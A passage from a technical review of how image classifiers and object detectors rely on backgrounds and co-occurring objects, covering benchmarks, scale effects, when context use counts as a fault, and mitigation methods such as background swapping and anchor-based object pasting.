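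Changing how a single network, ResNet-50, was trained had little effect on its gap. Training on finer classes lowered the gap by 2.3 points but also made the network less accurate on ordinary photographs. Training on more photographs left the gap almost unchanged, even though the largest training set was 16 times the size of the smallest and accuracy rose on every version of the test.

CLIP models have since scored higher on random-class backgrounds than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Rubinstein and colleagues measured 81.1% accuracy for CLIP with a ResNet-50 and 91.9% for CLIP with ViT-L/14, compared with 76.3% for the ImageNet model. These scores alone don't give the background gap, which also depends on each model's accuracy on same-class backgrounds.

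Hiding the background raised the two CLIP scores to 85.6% and 95.2%, so the random backgrounds may still have lowered these models' scores by 3 to 5 points. That estimate is uncertain because the method used the correct label to help select which part of each picture to keep. Without the label, ViT-L/14 scored 88.6%, lower than with the random background left in.

### Relative foreground sensitivity

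Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, proposed a ratio that allows for the ceiling. They added random noise to either the object or the background and measured accuracy each time. If *B* is the accuracy with noise on the background, *F* the accuracy with noise on the object, and *m* the average of the two, then

relative foreground sensitivity = (*B* − *F*) / (2 × min(*m*, 1 − *m*))

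The score is a model's accuracy with background noise minus its accuracy with object noise, divided by the largest difference possible for their average. It runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value means that noise on the object does relatively more harm. Suppose a model gets 80% right with background noise and 60% right with object noise. Its average is 70%, and two accuracies with that average can differ by at most 60 points (100% and 40%), so its score is 0.20 / (2 × 0.30) = 0.33. A model with 95% and 85% has a smaller difference but a higher score, 0.10 / (2 × 0.10) = 0.50. The score is unstable when both accuracies are near 100%. A model with 99% and 98% also scores 0.33, but a few pictures could change that a lot.

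The test used about 5,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, such as ships, dogs and trucks, with human-drawn outlines of the objects. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's weights fixed and trained one new layer to sort the photographs into the ten classes. They then tested every photograph ten times at each of seven noise strengths.

ResNets trained adversarially scored lowest, far below ordinary ResNets. Adversarial training uses pictures with tiny changes chosen to cause mistakes, to teach the network to resist them. The next lowest was SimCLR, a ResNet-50 trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar features to two altered copies of one photograph and different features to different photographs. CLIP, which applies contrastive learning to photographs and their captions, also scored lower than ordinary networks of the same type.

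The comparison with adversarially trained networks is the best controlled of these, because the networks share an architecture and a training set. The strength of the attacks used in training made little difference. SimCLR also learned from ImageNet photographs, but without their labels. CLIP differs from the ordinary networks in both its data and its training method.

Noise is an odd test of context because it damages the background without suggesting another class. A low score could mean that the network is sensitive to disturbances anywhere in the picture, not that it uses water as evidence for a ship. Two other results support the finding on adversarial training. Adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR also lost the most accuracy when the researchers painted the background grey, and adversarial training did not reduce the background gap when Xiao and colleagues tried it on ImageNet-9.

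Vision transformers' scores rose as the noise got stronger, while ResNets' scores stayed about the same. In a comparison of transformers, increasing the patch width from 16 to 32 pixels lowered the score.

Results also depended on the kind of object. For ships, noise on the background often did more harm than noise on the ship, so one model could get quite different results on two test sets with different classes. Heat maps would have missed much of the variation between models, because the maps overlapped with the objects to a similar degree even when the noise scores were far apart.

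### Larger networks and larger training sets

Results on scale are mixed for detectors and for models that learn without labels. On COCO, Gairola and colleagues reported that Co-DINO's typicality gap was 9.5 points with a ResNet-50 and 5.4 with Swin-L. Swin-L is both larger and a transformer, so size may not be the only reason for its smaller gap. Training the Swin-L model three times as long gave a gap of 5.6, and a version first trained on several datasets had a gap of 5.7.

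More training data, by contrast, seemed to widen the gap. It was 9.5 points for CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, and 11.0 points for OpenCLIP, which learned from 2 billion.

Gairola and colleagues compared models by size and by training data separately on the generated scenes of STRANGE-Bench. The gaps here are averages over scenes with zero to four companion objects.

| Change | Smaller or earlier model | Larger or later model | Gap (points) |
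|---|---|---|---|
| More data | CLIP, ViT-B/16 | OpenCLIP, ViT-B/16 | 10.8 → 14.7 |
| More data | DINOv1, ViT-B | DINOv3, ViT-B | 19.3 → 23.9 |
| Larger network | OpenCLIP, ViT-B/32 | OpenCLIP, ViT-H/14 | 16.5 → 11.0 |
| Larger network | DINOv3, ViT-S | DINOv3, ViT-H+ | 28.1 → 19.8 |

DINOv2 falls between DINOv1 and DINOv3 in both the amount of training data and the size of its gap, which was 21.5 points. Larger networks narrowed the gap but did not close it. OpenCLIP's gap was 11.4 points with ViT-L/14 and hardly changed with larger networks.

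There is fairly good evidence that larger networks do better on unusual combinations of objects. On scenes whose objects never appear together in COCO's training photographs, the score rose from 19.0 for the smallest DINOv3 network to 52.8 for the largest. Patch size doesn't explain this rise, because all the DINOv3 networks use the same patch size. It could account for some of OpenCLIP's improvement, because OpenCLIP's largest network uses smaller patches than its smallest. A ceiling effect is also unlikely to explain the DINOv3 result, because the ViT-B version averaged only 63.5 even in the usual scenes.

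The evidence on training data is weaker because the models differ in more than the amount of data. OpenCLIP was trained on a different collection of pictures than CLIP, and the three DINO versions also differ in how they were trained. A weak model can also have a small gap because it misses many objects in the usual scenes. These results therefore give no sign that more data of the same general kind reduces the gap, but they don't establish that more data increases it.

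### Eighteen CLIP models on COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 CLIP models on COVAR, their set of ImageNet objects that an image editor moved to new scenes. They concluded that training data quality matters as much as model size. The table shows some of the closest comparisons. Its last two columns give background-driven errors as a share of all pictures, calculated from CCI's results as before.

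| Network | Training data | Correct on new backgrounds | Background-driven errors | Background-driven errors, smaller objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 6.8% | 24.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 60.2% | 6.5% | 23.3% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6% | 6.8% | 21.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 56.5% | 7.4% | 21.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 59.1% | 6.4% | 20.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 5.9% | 20.4% |
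| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 6.3% | 22.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 10.4% | 38.4% |

The first three rows differ only in network size. A larger network made slightly fewer mistakes overall, but the background-driven errors stayed the same except when the objects were small. Those errors rose from 16.9% of mistakes for ViT-L/14 to 17.8% for ViT-bigG/14 only because the larger model made fewer mistakes of other kinds, not because it relied more on backgrounds.

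The four ViT-L/14 models differ only in their training data. DataComp-1B, a carefully filtered collection, gave the best results although it has about half as many pictures as LAION-2B. Its advantage in background-driven errors was about one percentage point. With ViT-B/32, however, the DataComp version made more of these errors than OpenAI's (10.4% against 7.3%), although it also received slightly larger images. In these comparisons, neither the quality nor the size of the training data made much difference to background-driven errors.

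Patch size had a larger apparent effect. With DataComp training, using 32-pixel patches instead of 16-pixel ones raised background-driven errors from 6.3% to 10.4%, and from 22.2% to 38.4% for smaller objects. A real effect is plausible because a larger patch mixes more of the background with the object. But CCI builds its heat maps from the same patches, and a large patch at the edge of a small object will count partly as background, so some of the increase could come from the measurement. With OpenAI's models, errors did not increase at normal object sizes but rose from 25.4% to 29.8% for smaller objects.

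Using higher-resolution images helped a little. The most accurate of the 18 models, a ViT-H/14 that takes images 378 pixels wide, correctly classified 65.2% of the images with new backgrounds, compared with 63.2% for the version that takes images 224 pixels wide. Its rate of background-driven errors was also lower, at 5.5% compared with 6.0%.

### Using an image generator as a classifier

Image generators can also classify pictures, and they may use the background differently. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, tested Stable Diffusion 2, a diffusion model. Such a model learns to generate pictures by removing noise from them under the guidance of a text prompt. It becomes a classifier in four steps:

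1. The program encodes the picture as a compact set of numbers and adds known noise, ε, to them.
2. For each possible label *c*, the model receives the label as a prompt and predicts the noise, ε̂(*c*).
3. The program calculates the squared error, |ε − ε̂(*c*)|², and averages it over 50 noise levels.
4. The answer is the label with the smallest average error.

Fathi and colleagues compared this classifier with an OpenCLIP model that has the same text encoder. They used pictures from 20 ImageNet classes, with original backgrounds, altered backgrounds or no background.

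| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Generated from the object's name | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| None | 81.3% | 97.1% |

The conflicting backgrounds lowered the diffusion classifier's scores by 15 to 19 points. Fathi and colleagues report a drop of about 2 points for OpenCLIP, but the drops calculated from their own scores are 5.5 and 7.4 points. They conclude that the diffusion classifier relies far more on context than OpenCLIP does.

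The ceiling accounts for much of this difference. Conflicting textures divided the odds of a correct answer by 4.1 for the diffusion classifier and 4.3 for OpenCLIP, and conflicting colours divided them by 3.2 and 3.4, so by this measure the two models were about equally sensitive to a conflicting background. Removing the background showed a larger difference, dividing the odds by 2.5 for the diffusion classifier but only 1.2 for OpenCLIP. This is reasonable evidence that the diffusion classifier relies more on the background, although a blank background may also be especially unfamiliar to a model trained to generate whole scenes.

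Fathi and colleagues attribute the reliance on backgrounds to the classifier adding up errors over the whole picture, which lets a large background outweigh a small object. Their heat maps partly support this, since whenever a background was present, more of the error fell on it than on the object at every noise level. But an error that is equally large for every label can't affect which label the classifier chooses, so a map for a single label doesn't show how much the background influenced the choice.

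A test with two to five objects gives more direct evidence that large objects make small ones harder for models to recognize. The models had to choose between a correct caption and one with a single object changed. When the captions named the largest object last and the change affected a smaller one, the diffusion classifier was right 58.5% of the time and OpenCLIP 76.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both scored above 95% when the changed object was the largest and was named first. Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture, showed similar trends in all these tests.

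### Why the studies seem to disagree

Comparisons between models are hard to combine because most of them change several things at once and they use different scores.

| Study | Models compared | What differs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Networks trained on the nine classes | Architecture and size | Gap |
| Xiao and colleagues | One ResNet-50 with more or fewer photographs | Amount of data only | Gap |
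| Moayeri and colleagues | Ordinary and adversarially trained ResNets | Training method only | Ratio |
| Gairola and colleagues | DINOv3 networks | Size only | Gap |
| Gairola and colleagues | CLIP and OpenCLIP | Source and amount of data | Gap |
| Agarwal and colleagues | CLIP models trained on LAION-2B | Size only | Accuracy on hard pictures, share of errors |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Four ViT-L/14 models | Source, filtering and amount of data | Accuracy on hard pictures, share of errors |
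| Fathi and colleagues | Diffusion classifier and OpenCLIP | Image network, training and way of answering | Loss of accuracy |

The 2020 study found that better networks are less easily misled, and the later study found that scale doesn't solve the problem. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the networks in the 2020 study improved through their architecture, and the later study also found smaller gaps in larger networks. The two studies broadly agree on training data, since neither found that more of it narrows the gap.

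CLIP scores 91.9% on random backgrounds but has a low relative foreground sensitivity. These results are compatible because a model that recognises objects well can do well on hard pictures and still lose a relatively large part of its remaining accuracy when something disturbs the background.

Changing the architecture has not removed the effect either, since all 35 models tested on ImageNet-OOC1k did worse when the object and background were less related. Testers can compare two models' reliance on context by choosing models that are equally accurate in the usual scenes, as in the CounterAnimal comparison of CLIP and ImageNet models. The ceiling then affects both models alike, and the one that loses less accuracy in unusual scenes relies less on context. If no such pair exists, reporting each model's accuracy in both kinds of scene, instead of only the difference, lets readers calculate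 the change in odds.

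## Deciding when the use of context is a fault

Choosing the model that relies least on context makes sense only if relying on context is a fault, and researchers disagree about when it is. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and sorted them by their objections to spurious correlations. 44% objected that the correlation would not hold on new data, 36% that it had nothing to do with the task, 28% that using it could cause harm, and 18% that a person would not use it. Some papers raised more than one objection. Only 4% used the causal definition from statistics, which is the textbook meaning of "spurious". People also use the scene to recognize objects, so comparing models with people does little to settle when using context is a fault.

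### The label names the object

The strictest view is that nothing outside an object should change a model's answer, so a cow should be labelled "cow" whether it stands on grass or sand. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) defines a model with this property as counterfactually invariant to the background, meaning that changing only the background would not change its answer. By this standard, a model that answers "cow" only because of the grass is defective even when its answer is correct.

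The advantage of this view is that nobody has to predict where the model will be used, but it is hard to decide what counts as irrelevant. Bell and Wang give the example of an ImageNet photograph of an angler holding up a tench, a freshwater fish. ImageNet has a label for the fish but not for the angler, so only the fish counts as relevant. With a different list of labels, the angler could be the object and the fish part of the context.

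### Context is evidence

The opposing view is that a model should use any information that helps. Torralba (2003), in *Contextual Priming for Object Detection*, built a program that predicts the objects in a scene from a coarse summary of it. The program learns which objects tend to appear with simple visual patterns across the whole picture, and a detector can use its predictions to concentrate on the places and sizes where objects are likely.

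Divvala, Hoiem and colleagues (2009), in *An Empirical Study of Context in Object Detection*, tested whether such predictions improve a good detector. Their detector judged each candidate box almost entirely by its contents. On the 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC 2008, adding predictions from the scene raised average precision from 18.2 to 19.4. A second step, which outlined each candidate object and corrected its score and box, raised it to 22.0. Divvala and colleagues count both steps as context, but the second relies heavily on the object's own colour, texture and shape, so the scene itself contributed only about 1.2 of the 3.8 points.

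Both steps together helped most when the object was hard to see. Average precision rose from 6.7 to 12.0 for small objects but only from 9.3 to 9.7 for large ones. Partly hidden objects also gained more than fully visible ones. When context wrongly lowered the score of a confident detection, the object was usually outside its normal setting.

A simple linear model in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) behaves much like the classifier with the blurred camel. It gives weight only to the features that cause the label, but when noise obscures them, it also gives weight to other features.

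A model that treats context as evidence can give it more weight for some objects than for others. Oliva and Torralba note that a fire hydrant always stands on the pavement, while a plate may be on a table, a shelf or a wall. The scene is therefore a better guide to the hydrant's location than to the plate's.

### The association must hold where the model is used

On a third view, whether using context is a fault depends on where the model is used. Using grass as evidence for cows is harmless on a farm but harmful at a zoo that keeps camels on grass. The association doesn't have to be causal to be useful. In Bell and Wang's example, the height of the tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon, so one could help predict the other for as long as there is a moon, even though neither causes the other.

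This view requires a description of where the model will be used, and Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely give one. "New data" cannot mean all possible data, because any correlation fails in some imaginable place. A correlation may hold in photographs from another city but not in photographs from another continent.

### Four hard cases

A dark, blurred lump on a desk may look as much like a bar of soap as a computer mouse. A model that ignores the desk has to guess, while one that uses it can answer "mouse" and will nearly always be right. On the strict view, the only answer that could be better is "unknown". That answer is reasonable if the program can pass the picture to a person, but not if it must name an object.

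Labels such as "bedside table" are harder for the strict view because they partly describe the setting. The same table next to a sofa is a side table. A model that changes its answer when a tester moves the table is applying the label correctly, but a background-swapping test would count the change as a mistake.

The strict view and the evidence view agree that a model is at fault if it answers "camel" for a sharp photograph of a cow on a beach. The animal's shape is overwhelming evidence for a cow and should outweigh the weak evidence against one from the sand. Hermann and colleagues found that networks tend to give backgrounds more weight than is optimal. The two views disagree only when the cow is a distant brown speck, because "camel" might then be the best available guess. On the third view, the mistake hardly matters in a program for inland farms.

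The missing safety device is a problem for the third view. Suppose a program checks photographs of factory machines for a protective guard, and 99% of the machines have one. The association holds at this factory, so using it seems legitimate. But the inspector already knows that machines usually have guards and wants to find the ones that don't. A program that always answered "guard present" would be 99% accurate but would miss every machine without a guard. Deciding whether the use of context is a fault therefore requires considering the consequences of mistakes as well as whether the association holds.

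### When using context stops paying

The following invented numbers show how often context can mislead before a model would do better without it. A model that uses context gets 95% of pictures right where the context fits the object and 70% where it misleads. A model that uses only the object gets 90% right in both. If context misleads in a share *q* of the pictures, the first model's accuracy in per cent is

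95 × (1 − *q*) + 70 × *q* = 95 − 25*q*

This equals 90 when *q* = 5/25 = 0.2. The model that uses context is therefore better on average when context misleads in fewer than 20% of pictures. It scores 93.75% when context misleads in 5% of pictures and 85% when it misleads in 40%.

Mohammad and Younis point out in *Shift-Reliance Alignment* that lines like these cross at most once, so the better model changes at most once as misleading pictures become more common. This assumes that those pictures stay equally difficult. Their results show that the difficulty can differ a lot between collections, so a tester should measure the 70% on pictures from where the model will be used.

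A similar trade-off can occur in real models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports on two vision-language models that received further training on misleading examples. As the training covered more kinds of misleading correlation, the models did better on kinds they had not seen and worse on ordinary examples.

### Unequal costs and unequal groups

The 20% figure treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose instead that a mistake on a misleading picture costs *c* times as much as one on a fitting picture. In every 100 fitting pictures, using context prevents 5 mistakes. In every 100 misleading ones, it adds 20. The two models cost the same when 5 × (1 − *q*) = 20 × *c* × *q*, which gives

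*q* = 1 / (1 + 4*c*)

If all mistakes are equally serious, this is 20%. If mistakes on misleading pictures are ten times as serious as other mistakes, it falls to about 2.4%. If they are a quarter as serious, it rises to 50%.

For the factory, suppose that 10 of 1,000 machines have no guard and that the same accuracies apply. The table gives the expected number of mistakes.

| | Uses context | Object only |
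|---|---|---|
| False alarms (guard present) | 49.5 | 99 |
| Missing guards overlooked | 3 | 1 |
| All mistakes | 52.5 | 100 |

The model that uses context makes about half as many mistakes as the object-only model, but it overlooks three missing guards instead of one. The object-only model is the better choice if overlooking a missing guard is worse than about 25 false alarms, as it surely is for most dangerous machines.

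The average can also hide a higher error rate for one group. Suppose context misleads in 10% of all pictures, so the model that uses it scores 92.5%, compared with 90% for the object-only model. If all those misleading pictures come from one group of homes that supplies a fifth of the collection, context misleads in half of that group's pictures. The model that uses context would then get 82.5% of that group's pictures right and 95% of everyone else's, whereas the object-only model would get 90% right for both.

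If the aim is to maximize accuracy for the worst-served group, the break-even point applies to that group's pictures alone. Using context then helps only if it misleads in fewer than 20% of them, which would be just 4% of the whole collection in this example. Some uses of context, such as inferring a cook's gender from the kitchen, may be unacceptable however rarely they mislead.

### What removing a cue can cost

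The object-only model in these examples is equally accurate everywhere, but removing a cue from a real model can have more complicated effects. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) showed that it can lower accuracy even when the cue adds no information. The proof covers linear models under three conditions: the main features determine the answer exactly, there are fewer training examples than features, and training chooses the smallest weights that fit the training data.

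The simplest example has two main features, *z*₁ and *z*₂, and the right answer is 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂. The cue is *s* = *z*₁ + α*z*₂, where α is a fixed number. The only training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, so the cue is 1 and the answer is 2.

Without the cue, the smallest weights that fit are 2 for *z*₁ and 0 for *z*₂. With it, they are 1 for *z*₁ and 1 for the cue. Since the cue contains α*z*₂, the second model in effect gives *z*₂ a weight of α. The correct weight is 2, so adding the cue brings the model closer to it if α is between 0 and 4 and further from it if α is below 0 or above 4. The training data contained no evidence about the effect of *z*₂, so the weight it gets through the cue is only a guess. Adding the cue will change accuracy most, for better or worse, in a group whose members differ mainly in *z*₂.

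Khani and Liang found a similar pattern with a small neural network that predicted whether celebrities were wearing lipstick. They trained it on 1,000 labelled photographs, with or without an extra input indicating whether the person wore earrings. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Person in the photograph | Share of photographs | With earring input | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lipstick or earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
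| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| All | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 |

Removing the input lowered performance by one point on average, but the effect ranged from a loss of 10.9 points to a gain of 25.8. The group that the model had served worst gained the most, so someone concerned about that group would probably accept the lower average.

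These results don't directly predict what happens when a model loses the background, because hiding a background also removes pixels from the image. This experiment removed only the separate input, and the photographs still showed the earrings. The effect may also be smaller for models with plenty of training data, since the difference shrank with more training examples in a similar experiment on pairs of handwritten digits.

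Removing one cue can also increase reliance on another. When Khani and Liang took away an input for hair colour, the network became slightly easier to mislead with the earring input. A tester who suppresses one cue should therefore test the others again.

### Looking for features that stay the same

Causal reasoning may offer a way to decide which features are safe without judging each one by hand. A cow looks the way it does because it is a cow, wherever it stands, while the grass around it depends on where someone took the photograph. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed training on data from several environments, such as photographs from different countries, and keeping only features whose relation to the label stays the same in all of them.

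Suppose cows and camels are equally common in two countries. In the first, 80% of the cows and 20% of the camels stand on grass. In the second, the figures are 90% and 10%. An animal on grass is then a cow 80% of the time in the first country and 90% in the second. Because this probability differs between the countries, the method should reject grass as a cue and keep the animal's shape, which indicates a cow equally well in both.

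The main difficulty is finding environments that differ in the right way. If the figures were 90% and 10% in both countries, grass would look as dependable as shape, and the method would have no basis for rejecting it. Shuffling one collection and splitting it in two creates this problem. Splitting it by an arbitrary property can produce differences but may also introduce new misleading correlations.

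Arjovsky and colleagues proved that the method works for linear models if there are enough training environments and they vary sufficiently, but the number required grows with the number of parameters in the feature extractor. They had no such proof for neural networks. A few environments were often enough in their experiments, but these used simulated data and digits coloured red or green. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports only a modest benefit on coloured digits. With 500 training images, the method scored 72.0% when the colours changed, compared with 69.0% for ordinary training and 82.0% for a model that saw the digits in grey.

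Even when the method works, it discards information that might be useful. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) argues that a model should instead relearn in each new place what the changeable features mean. A classifier that uses only shape could label the animals at a new site, and a second program could learn from those labels whether grass goes with cows there. The first classifier needs to be only slightly better than chance, provided the second program corrects for its mistakes and has enough unlabelled photographs.

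The proof requires that, among animals of one species at one site, the shape evidence is unrelated to the background. Long grass that hides the legs would break this condition, because it would make a cow's shape harder to recognise on grass than on sand.

### Questions for a particular use

1. Can people name the object without its surroundings? If they can't name a clear cut-out on plain grey, the label may depend on the setting, and a background-swapping test is unsuitable.
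2. How often does context mislead where the model will work? A tester can label a random sample of pictures from that place. If 10 of 200 are misleading, the true share is probably between about 3% and 9%, which may be too wide a range if the break-even point lies inside it.
3. How accurate is each candidate model on the misleading pictures and on the rest? There may be too few misleading ones in a random sample, so the tester may have to collect more of them separately.
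4. Is the purpose to find exceptions? If so, the tester should report the share of exceptions that the model overlooks, since overall accuracy will hardly reflect it.
5. What does each kind of mistake cost, and do the misleading pictures come mainly from one group of people or places? The break-even calculation then needs those costs, and a separate result for each group.
6. Can the program decline to answer? If a person can check unclear pictures, there is less reason to let the scene decide.
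7. What could change the association? A new site, season or camera is a reason to measure the share of misleading pictures again.

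## Reducing reliance on context

Researchers have tried to reduce reliance on context by changing the training data or the training objective, and by correcting a trained model's outputs. They often measure success by how much the gap shrinks between scores on images of objects in usual and unusual contexts, but the gap can also shrink because the model got worse on the usual ones.

Mosaic, a common technique that stitches four training photographs into one, reduces reliance on context. Gairola and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 version of the object detector Co-DINO in several ways and measured its average precision on COCO photographs with usual and unusual combinations of objects.

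| Training | Usual | Unusual | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.2 | 44.0 | 9.2 |
| Mosaic | 46.1 | 39.7 | 6.4 |
| Pasting in unusual companions | 54.0 | 45.5 | 8.5 |

Mosaic produces the smallest gap but also the worst detector. The method in the last row, explained below, hardly changes the gap but improves both scores. A method is a real improvement if it raises the score on unusual images without lowering the score on usual ones. If the score on usual images falls, whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often context will be misleading where the model is used.

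### Training on new backgrounds

The most direct method is to train on composite images whose backgrounds are unrelated to the object's class. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on the random-class version of ImageNet-9. It scored 17.3 points higher on random-class backgrounds than a network trained on whole photographs, and 22.3 points higher on next-class backgrounds. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the five test sets that show the object, so its background gap was no larger than that, compared with about 20 points for the network trained on whole photographs.

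However, accuracy on whole photographs fell by 12.8 points, from 86.0% to 73.2%. Some of that loss probably comes from no longer using helpful backgrounds, and some from training on objects that were damaged when they were cut out. If random-class composites stand in for photographs with misleading context, the new network is more accurate on average only when context is misleading in more than about 43% of pictures (12.8 / (12.8 + 17.3)). The true threshold may be higher, because part of the network's 17.3-point gain on the composites could come from getting used to pasted objects.

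Making composites normally requires an outline of every object. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, reduced this work by training a program to find the objects:

1. People mark which patches of a few hundred photographs contain the object, using a coarse grid.
2. A small network learns from these labels and marks the object in all the other training photographs.
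3. An inpainting model fills the hole that the object leaves.
4. During training, each object goes onto a randomly chosen background after a random change of size, position and angle.

Background swapping was tested on Waterbirds with 287 labelled pictures. In the harder version of the test, all 240 training pictures of birds in mismatched scenery were removed, so that the background predicted the label perfectly. An ordinary ResNet-50 then got 33.4% right on the worst combination of bird and scenery. One trained with background swapping, which doesn't need mismatched pictures in the training data because it makes its own, got 92.2%. DFR, which retrains only the last layer on equal numbers of each combination, scored 90.7% when mismatched pictures were available and 15.1% when they weren't.

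The choice of fill matters much less here than it did in the background-only tests. Filling the hole with the picture's average colour lowered accuracy by only a few points, probably because each background gets a new object at random, so the shape of the old hole no longer predicts the label. Errors in the mask matter more, because masks that missed parts of the bird lowered accuracy sharply, although masks that were too large did little harm.

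Waterbirds is a favourable test because its own pictures are composites. The other two test sets consist of computer-generated pictures. On one, with four kinds of vehicle, accuracy on the worst combination rose from 9.5% to 87.2%. On the other, with four dog breeds, results on six tasks ranged from no improvement to a gain of 38 points, and CLIP, with no extra training, did better than the method on three of them. These results don't show how much the method would help on ordinary photographs or what drawbacks it would have.

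### Pasting in unusual companions

Changing the background doesn't deal with co-occurring objects, so Gairola and colleagues developed Anchor-Atypicality Sampling (AAS), which pastes objects that rarely accompany what is already in the picture. It takes the class of the largest object as the anchor, *a*, and chooses each pasted class, *j*, with probability

*P*(*j* | *a*) ∝ π(*j*) × exp(β × *A*(*a*, *j*)), where *A*(*a*, *j*) = (1 − NPMI(*a*, *j*)) / 2

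Here π(*j*) is the same for every class, and β sets how strongly the method favours unusual pairs. At β = 0 every class is equally likely; the researchers used β = 3.5. Pairs that never occur together in COCO's training photographs get *A* = 1.

In the earlier invented example, microwaves had an NPMI of 0.40 with toasters, which gives an *A* value of 0.30, and cars had an NPMI of −0.23, which gives about 0.62. For a picture of a toaster, AAS would choose a car about 3 times as often as a microwave. It would choose a giraffe, which never appears with a toaster, about 12 times as often as a microwave.

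In the full recipe, the network first trains with ordinary pasting, which picks objects without regard to the anchor. For the last part of training, the researchers add 7,805 generated scenes of unusual combinations and use AAS to choose what to paste. Finally, they average the network's weights with those of a network trained with ordinary pasting throughout.

The next table gives F1 for DINOv3 with all its weights fine-tuned. The scores for generated scenes are averages over STRANGE-Bench scenes with zero to four companions. Some gaps differ slightly from the differences between the scores shown because of rounding.

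| Training | Photographs, usual | Photographs, unusual | Gap | Generated, usual | Generated, unusual | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.8 | 74.3 | 5.5 | 89.7 | 67.5 | 22.2 |
| Pasting real objects | 78.8 | 75.1 | 3.7 | 91.4 | 87.1 | 4.3 |
| Pasting real and generated objects | 80.2 | 76.1 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 94.4 | −0.7 |
| The same with AAS | 80.6 | 76.8 | 3.9 | 94.6 | 95.5 | −0.8 |

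This is a real gain, since the scores on unusual images rose and the others didn't fall, but ordinary pasting accounts for nearly all of it. Over four training runs each, the gap on photographs averaged 4.2 points with ordinary pasting and 4.1 with AAS, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. AAS helped Co-DINO more on the generated scenes, where it raised the score with unusual co-occurring objects from 89.0 to 90.7.

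Gairola and colleagues also tried the opposite approach with DINOv3, using inpainting to erase the companion object from photographs that showed exactly two kinds of object. Seeing an object alone apparently doesn't prepare a network to recognize it beside unusual companions. The gap on generated scenes fell only from 20.0 to 18.2 points, the gap on photographs rose from 4.8 to 5.2, and overall F1 dropped slightly.

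### Why the generated gap closes and the real one doesn't

Pasting with AAS removed the whole 22-point gap on generated scenes but only 1.6 of the 5.5 points on photographs. One likely reason is that the two gaps have different causes. Object size is matched in the generated scenes, so most of that gap should come from the companions, which pasting addresses. Part of the gap on photographs may come from objects that are harder to see, which new companions in training can't fix. The generated combinations are also more extreme, since many never occur in COCO's training photographs, whereas the test on photographs uses only pairs that occur there at least once.

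The improvement might also come from familiarity with the benchmark's images, because the 7,805 added training scenes come from the same generator. None of them are test images, but a network could still learn how the generator draws objects and lays out scenes. Gairola and colleagues found that the gap stayed closed on test scenes made up entirely of the half of COCO's 80 classes that the added scenes leave out. AAS also still helped Co-DINO and Grounding DINO on scenes from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, although that model is a close relative of the benchmark's generator. The table has stronger evidence that familiarity with the generator can't explain most of the improvement, since pasting only real objects, with no generated pictures, already cut the gap from 22.2 to 4.3 points.

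The benefit almost disappears on photographs from another collection, Objects365, which are a harder test. DINOv3's gap there was 7.9 points with standard training and 7.7 with AAS, and its score with unusual companions rose only from 32.2 to 32.3. So AAS does teach the network to recognise clear objects among unusual companions, but it will probably improve results on real photographs by one or two points at most.

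### Changing what training rewards

Another approach keeps the same photographs but changes what the network learns from them. Singh and colleagues proposed two methods for multi-label classifiers. The first penalises the network when the regions it uses to recognise an object overlap with those it uses for another object that often appears with it. The second, called feature splitting, divides the network's features into two halves. When a training photograph shows a skateboard with a person, both halves contribute to the score for "skateboard". When it shows a skateboard alone, the training program replaces the second half with its average over recent photographs, so only the first half can learn from that photograph. This should lead the first half to represent the skateboard itself and the second half to represent its context.

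Singh and colleagues reported that both methods improved recognition of objects that appeared without the objects they usually appear with, and maintained overall performance. Kim and colleagues repeated the work and did not reproduce some of the gains. In the original study, feature splitting was tested on 16 pairs of animal attributes, such as "long-legged" and "domestic". It raised the average score from 21.0 to 22.6 when an attribute appeared without the one it usually appears with. Two pairs accounted for all of that rise, but neither improved in the repeat, where the average fell from 21.1 to 20.8. These are pairs of attributes, so this result doesn't show how well feature splitting works for objects. The method also handles only pairs that someone has identified in advance.

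Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, changed the training goal for CLIP and SigLIP 2, a similar model. Both turn a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the embedding of a composite is close to the sum of the embeddings of its object and its background. If an object appears on enough random backgrounds, the average of the embeddings should therefore keep the object and reduce the backgrounds to a constant that is the same for every class. The method uses this average as a target:

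1. Paste one object onto many backgrounds, run the original model on each composite and average the embeddings.
2. Train a copy of the model so that its embedding of the object on any new background points in the same direction as that average.

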